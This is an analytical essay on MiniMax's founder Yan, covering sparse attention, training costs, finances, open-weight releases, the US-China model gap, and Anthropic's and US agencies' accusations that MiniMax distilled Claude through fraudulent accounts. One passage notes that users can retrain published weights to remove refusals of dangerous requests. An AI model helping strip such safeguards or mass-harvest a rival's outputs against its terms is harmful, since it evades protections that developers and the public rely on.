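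They tested the method on a model with 109 billion parameters and found that it performed about as well as full attention. With a million tokens of text, it needed 28.4 times less attention computation per token. The reduction isn't larger because the scoring step still has to go over the whole text. By their formula, attention to the selected text alone would take about 1/250 of the computation of full attention, so scoring accounts for nearly all the computation that remains. On Nvidia's H800 chips, the model processed its input 14.2 times faster and generated its output 7.6 times faster. Sun, one of the paper's authors, had predicted in his post on M2 that such methods would gradually prevail as texts grew longer.

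### What M1 cost

The best-known figure in MiniMax's case for efficiency is the cost of M1's reinforcement learning. *MiniMax-M1* puts the rental cost at US$534,700 for 512 H800 chips over three weeks, or about US$2 per chip per hour, which is believable.

The US$534,700 covers only M1's reinforcement learning and leaves out earlier training, salaries and failed experiments. Before that stage, MiniMax took MiniMax-Text-01, a finished model with 456 billion parameters, trained it on another 7.5 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on worked examples of reasoning. Many readers took the figure for the cost of the whole model. *China's MiniMax debuts M1 AI model* (Sternlicht, 2025) reported it as what the company had spent on renting the computing power to train M1, and compared it with outside estimates of more than US$100 million for GPT-4o.

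MiniMax spent US$124.3 million on research and development in the first half of 2025, when it released M1, so the famous figure equals less than 0.5% of that spending. It shows that a company could add strong reasoning to an existing model very cheaply, but it is little guide to what a company without such a model would have to spend.

### Is computing power a constraint?

When the Global Times asked Yan in January 2026 how MiniMax dealt with its limited computing power, he said he didn't see computing power or data as obstacles, because innovation could solve both. He cared more about designing training and inference together so that the same chips could do more. According to 字母榜, he said on the autumn podcast that computing power was always a constraint, "especially for a Chinese AI company".

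The two answers are compatible, because a company can work around a constraint. Yan added on the podcast that constraints had made his team better engineers and researchers. But his emphasis did change, and the audience may explain part of it. In January he was speaking to a state-run newspaper, days after meeting the premier, and in the autumn to a foreign shareholder who had asked whether plentiful computing power had spoiled the American laboratories.

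That summer, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that American export controls on advanced chips had held back Chinese laboratories and that "they talk about it all the time". Yan's argument at WAIC was about research, where ingenuity can stretch a small number of chips. A company with a popular model needs enough chips to serve all its customers at once, so ingenuity there has to reduce the computing each answer needs. In August Yan said that MiniMax was adapting M3 and the video model H3 to Chinese-made chips and would soon bring a large cluster of them online.

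MiniMax's video, image, music and speech models compete for the same resources. Yan admitted on the podcast that the company might have made faster progress early on if it had concentrated on one of them. He didn't know what form the final model would take, so he started on all of them and planned to merge them later. He still thinks that several kinds of data give a model more to learn from and that scaling will eventually require them. By August 2026, though, MiniMax gave text models priority for computing power and used about four times as much to train them as it did to train video models.

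### The largest post-training system

Yan's most ambitious idea is to use cheap inference to train better models. Models run inference whenever they attempt a task during reinforcement learning or write training data. If each attempt needs less computing power, the same chips can run more of them. Yan said in August that M3.1 was meant to cut inference costs to about a third of M3's at launch, which would allow roughly three times as many attempts for the same money.

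On the podcast he suggested that MiniMax might at some point have the largest post-training system of any company and reach the frontier of intelligence that way. He even read the plan into the company's name, with "Mini" for the cost of inference and "Max" for the limits of intelligence. (In January he had told the Global Times that the name came from the minimax algorithm in game theory.)

The mechanism makes sense, and MiniMax has room to use it, since it plans to raise reinforcement learning's share of computing power well above the level for M4. Having the largest system is much harder. To run as many attempts as a rival with ten times the computing power, MiniMax would need inference that is ten times as efficient, and the rival's inference is becoming more efficient too. MiniMax also loses much of its advantage by publishing its models and the code for its sparse attention. Yan set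 no date, so this is best read as a research direction.

### Revenue, losses and the run rate

All of this depends on money that MiniMax doesn't yet earn. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was US$116.6 million, almost four times as much as a year earlier and more than in the whole of 2025, but it lost US$358.0 million. The company prefers to use an adjusted net loss of US$293.0 million, which excludes share-based pay, listing costs and changes in the value of certain financial liabilities.

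The unadjusted loss shrank by 11% from the year before, but only because the earlier figure included a US$253.9 million accounting charge, mostly on investors' preferred shares. The adjusted loss, which is closer to what the business itself loses, more than doubled.

Yan also cites an annual run rate of more than US$800 million in August. That is August's revenue multiplied by 12, so it implies about US$67 million for the month, compared with an average of about US$19 million a month in the first half. The jump is remarkable if it lasts. But the run rate assumes eleven more months like August, and revenue may fall because customers can switch models quickly.

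Yan plans to make MiniMax profitable by cutting the cost of inference, keeping prices low and letting revenue grow faster than costs. MiniMax points out that research spending grew by 139% while revenue grew by 283%. In dollars, however, research spending rose by US$173 million and revenue by US$86 million. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, improved from 12.1% to 17.9%. At that margin, a full year of revenue at the August rate would leave about US$143 million for research, which cost more than twice that in the first half alone. The company had US$1.32 billion in cash at the end of June, before its July fundraising, so it can cover its losses for some time. Yan gave no date for turning a profit when Burns raised the subject on the podcast.

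## Why does he release model weights, and how does he see the race with American labs?

MiniMax releases the weights of the models it spends heavily to build, even though it still loses hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Yan's commercial reasons for this make sense for a company behind the leaders, although the licence on MiniMax's H3 video model is more restrictive than his statements about openness suggest. He also argues that AGI shouldn't belong to any one company or country. His comparisons with American laboratories are harder to trust, partly because Anthropic and three American agencies have accused MiniMax of training its models on the outputs of American models.

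### January 2025

MiniMax released its first open-weight models, the MiniMax-01 series, on 15 January 2025. Yan said around then that if the company were starting over, "we would have gone open source on day one". It isn't clear whether he said this before or after 20 January, when DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made Chinese open models famous. KrASIA quoted the remark from an undated "recent interview" in an article that also mentions a MiniMax speech model launched on 20 January, so the article came out no earlier than that day. R1 can't have prompted the MiniMax-01 release, which came five days earlier. But DeepSeek had published the weights of an earlier model, V3, in December 2024, so MiniMax already had an example to follow.

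MiniMax could have released its model weights from the start, though that would have been unusual. According to TMTPost's *下跌周期中的MinMax* (2026), Yan recalled on the *Invest in Progress* podcast, released on 3 November 2026, that MiniMax was the only Chinese company working on large language models before ChatGPT, and that about 20 more soon joined. He seems to have forgotten Zhipu, which worked with Tsinghua University on the large model GLM-130B and published its weights with the university in August 2022.

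### What MiniMax gains

Yan's first stated reason for releasing weights was that MiniMax needed a technology brand. People knew the company for its apps, and outsiders can't verify claims about a model they can't inspect. Publishing the weights and a 68-page paper let engineers check MiniMax's claims. This helps the brand only when the model is good, because engineers can also inspect a model like M3, which Yan later called "very bad".

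His second reason is trust. In January 2026 he told the Global Times that Chinese laboratories had started as followers, and that their open releases had won them attention and trust worldwide. It seems right that open releases build trust, especially for a Chinese company selling abroad, because developers who have the weights can keep using the model if MiniMax raises its prices or a government blocks its service. But in the same interview Yan attributed M2's popularity with developers to its price, which he said was a tenth of that of the top models. Since M2 is both cheap and open, we can't tell from its popularity which of the two attracted developers.

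Yan has also compared open models to Android, reasoning that whoever is behind the leader has to be open. Apple kept the iPhone's software to itself. Google came later, let other manufacturers use Android, and gained them as allies. The comparison is weaker on revenue. Google could give Android away because it earned money from search and apps on the phones. MiniMax earns much of its money by running its models for customers, and unless the licence forbids it, anyone with enough chips can run a published model and compete with MiniMax.

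The fourth reason is that outsiders improve the models and find uses for them that MiniMax has no time to explore. 字母榜 reports that Yan cited H3 as evidence on the podcast, saying that people had downloaded it about 25 million times in the previous month and that developers had made some 300 models from it in the first two weeks. One of these, H3 Max from the American company fal.ai, can make five seconds of video in three seconds. Because that is faster than the video plays, a developer could build a round-the-clock AI broadcast that responds to viewers' requests.

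H3 Max is better evidence than the totals, because download counts usually include automated repeat downloads of the same files, and counts of derived models usually include compressed copies. The totals are also a little hard to reconcile. By 6 December H3 had passed 200 million downloads in about four months, an average of 50 million a month, twice the figure Yan gave on the podcast. Downloads may have sped up, or the two figures may count different things.

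Yan said MiniMax learns what its model can do and what it lacks by seeing what these developers try. This needn't conflict with his view that more users don't make models improve faster, because a developer who retrains a video model to run faster has done research that MiniMax may be able to copy.

Finally, companies and governments can run an open model on their own machines, which keeps their data private and lets them adapt the model, but this doesn't obviously bring MiniMax any revenue. Its revenue from business services rose about eightfold in the first half of 2026, to US$73.9 million, or 63.4% of the total. According to TMTPost, the company attributed this mainly to more use of its hosted models, more paying users and businesses adopting its token plans. So most of the growth seems to have come from customers who let MiniMax run the models for them. Some of them may have tried the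 free weights first, which would support Yan's claim that openness helps sales, but the revenue figures can't show how many did.

### Open until AGI

Yan made his strongest promise on the podcast: "We intend to stay open source until AGI is achieved" (translated back from 字母榜's Chinese). Nothing in the published accounts binds the company to this intention.

MiniMax's releases have broadly matched it so far. Within about a month of releasing M3, the company had a collection for it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It published the weights of H3-Image, an image model, on 11 November, eight days after the podcast came out. At the partner day in December, Yan counted M4 among China's open models.

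H3 is only partly open. MiniMax published the weights but kept one component, H3-Context-IR, as a hosted service. That component interprets complicated requests that mix text, images and other material. The licence also restricts where people may use the model, and a company whose product earns more than US$20 million a year needs MiniMax's written permission to use H3 in it. These terms hardly affect hobbyists or small firms, but they stop a large competitor from building a business on MiniMax's work without permission, which partly solves the money problem in the Android comparison.

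The promise also depends on the Chinese government. On 23 October MiniMax announced that it had registered technology exports with the commerce ministry. The registration covers the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and future models. If the ministry refused to register a future model, Yan might be unable to publish it even if he wanted to.

The word "until" is odd, given his other views. If AGI is too important for one company to own, the weights of the first AGI would be the most important ones to publish, but his promise ends when AGI arrives. He may have meant only that MiniMax would stay open until it reached its goal, but someone who thought AGI was too dangerous to publish could make the same promise.

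### Will anyone monopolise AI?

At WAIC in July 2025, Yan gave three reasons why no single company would control AI, according to MiniMax's transcript. He said companies train their models towards different aims, such as reliability or imagination, so different kinds of model will coexist. Advanced applications also increasingly combine several specialised models, which makes it harder for any one model to dominate. He added that open models are catching up quickly, though he accepted that the best performance might still come from closed ones.

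The first two reasons show that there will be many models, but one company could own them all. A large lab can train one model to be reliable and another to be imaginative, and it can supply every agent in a team. MiniMax has also moved away from separate specialists, since M4 combines the abilities of the company's expert models.

His argument therefore depends mostly on open models, and the obstacle there is money. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) points out that traditional open-source software relies mainly on people giving their time, whereas training a model also takes a lot of hardware and energy, which somebody has to pay for. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, supports several of the arguments for openness. MiniMax's investors are paying, and they will presumably want a return. If Dylan Patel is right that OpenAI and Anthropic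 will take most new computing power by 2028, open laboratories will also have to keep catching up with companies whose lead in resources is growing.

Yan wants AI to belong to everyone, but it hardly would if three companies shared the market, even though he would be right that no one monopolized it. On the podcast he said that the people who use, develop and study models all help them grow and should share in the abilities that result. He had told the Global Times that AGI would have to be infrastructure for all of humanity. This is mostly a claim about access, and open weights give a good deal of it to people who have the hardware. But they give those people no say in what MiniMax trains next, and no share of its profits apart from the fund for open-source developers that Yan promised in July.

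Releasing weights also raises a safety objection. A company that runs its own model can close a user's account, fix a weakness or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't retrieve the copies on other people's machines. Users can also retrain a published model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Artzi accepts that these concerns have some weight. He compares the safeguards on closed models to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table, which isn't foolproof but helps. He adds that regulators would find a few large companies easier to oversee, and that if a model broke into someone's systems, the victim would have a company to hold responsible.

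Supporters of openness reply that closed models concentrate power and that a variety of models helps stop everyone thinking the same way. Open models that run on people's own devices also protect privacy, and academics need weights they can study. These are good reasons to publish most models, but they don't answer the point about recall. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous even if academics can study it. The sensible policy seems to be to test each model for dangerous abilities before publishing it and hold back any that fail. Yan's promise, as reported, doesn't include that condition.

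### How far behind is China?

In July 2024, according to TMTPost, Yan said that the best American models were stronger than the Chinese ones, but that China had more engineers, perhaps three to five times as many as Silicon Valley. That ratio is weak evidence about who will build the best model, because MiniMax has only about 500 employees and the American labs recruit from all over the world, including China. By January 2026 Yan was calling talent the industry's biggest barrier, and he talked about attracting good people and getting the best out of them rather than how many there were.

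The "5% gap" dates from December 2025. Yan told Lawrence Burns, who was visiting him in China, that the best Chinese models had reached about 95% of the performance of the best American ones at a tenth of the cost. That month he also told Luo Yonghao that American companies were about 5% ahead technically and spent 50 to 100 times as much. Both ratios could be right, since the first may refer to the cost of a model and the second to a company's total spending. Yan gave Burns the lower ratio a few weeks before MiniMax's listing, in which Burns's trust invested about £20 million, so it was partly a sales pitch.

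What it means to be 5% behind depends on the test. If an American model gets 95% of the questions right and a Chinese model gets 90%, the Chinese model has about 95% of the American score but makes twice as many mistakes. The difference can be far larger for agents. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of tasks, while one that gets each step right 94% of the time will finish only 29%. On an easy test, both models might score 100%, and there would be no gap.

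A more useful measure of the gap is how many months pass before a Chinese model can do what an American one already could. MiniMax-01 came out eight months after GPT-4o and roughly matched it on several common tests. In July 2026, Artzi wrote that Chinese open models seemed to have taken a major step towards closing the gap, but that nobody yet knew how much of it remained. He also called public benchmarks "a very poor measure" of what models can do.

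When Burns asked on the podcast how the gap had changed since his visit, Yan gave no new percentage. He said that the last 5% might be harder than the first 95%, and that Chinese and American models had improved at about the same rate over the previous three years. If so, the gap has stayed roughly the same. He had sounded more hopeful in January, when he told Yang that the gap was "never static" and depended on sustained investment and choosing the right direction. He also thought the gap was smaller for models that handle images and video, because OpenAI had started serious work on them around 2021, three years after it started on text.

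Yan expects China and the United States to keep developing differently. He said on the podcast that the American ecosystem builds closed systems with huge amounts of capital, while the Chinese one builds a collaborative system through efficiency. This is partly right, but there are exceptions on both sides. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps its Seedance video model closed, and OpenAI has published the weights of some models.

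### Training on American models' outputs

Yan attributes China's progress to efficiency. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic offered a less flattering explanation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of using the answers to improve their own models. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Anthropic accepts that it is a normal technique, which laboratories use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but its terms of service forbid competitors from distilling Claude.

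MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, about four fifths of the total. Anthropic linked them to the company through technical records and by comparing their timing with MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic said it caught the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model in question, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

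In September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that in late 2025 MiniMax used Claude and Google's Gemini to improve M2's reasoning and programming. It describes distillation as the core of these companies' development and concludes that it saved them a lot of time and money.

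ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China rejected the accusations. According to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), the commerce ministry said they had no basis in fact or law. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at Yan's old employer, SenseTime, had made a different argument in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba as well. Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) quotes him calling distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leaders. Anthropic does compete with these companies and gains if governments restrict them, but a technique being common doesn't give a company permission to use it on somebody else's model. MiniMax sets conditions on the use of H3, so it can hardly object in principle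 to Anthropic setting conditions on the use of Claude.

Anthropic's accusation against MiniMax is specific, and Anthropic probably has good records of who used its service, though outsiders can't inspect them. The dates in the agencies' advisory are less reliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. It also lists Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, although Google released it in November 2025, a few weeks after M2 came out. The claim about Gemini could still be true of a later model in the M2 series.

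Even if the accusations are right, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of MiniMax's progress came from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as the core question. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 13 million of them would total 130 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 7.5 trillion that MiniMax used for the extra training of M1's base model. But good examples of how to finish a difficult task are far more useful than ordinary text, and post-training needs much less data.

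Anthropic lists the alleged targets as agentic programming and tool use. This is awkward for Yan, because he named programming and tool use when he told the Global Times that M2 matched the top models at a tenth of the price. Distillation can also make a model cheaper to run, because it helps a small model do what would otherwise need a bigger one, so M2's low price could also be partly due to distilling Claude.

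Even if Chinese companies progressed partly by learning from American models, MiniMax's design work would still count for a good deal. Sparse attention saves computation wherever a model's training data came from, and fal.ai didn't need Claude to make H3 faster. But such learning would most weaken Yan's claim that Chinese companies reached 95% of American performance for a small fraction of the spending, because American companies would have paid for some of that progress, and it would have cost more without them. Open models would also be less independent of closed ones than Yan's argument against monopoly requires.
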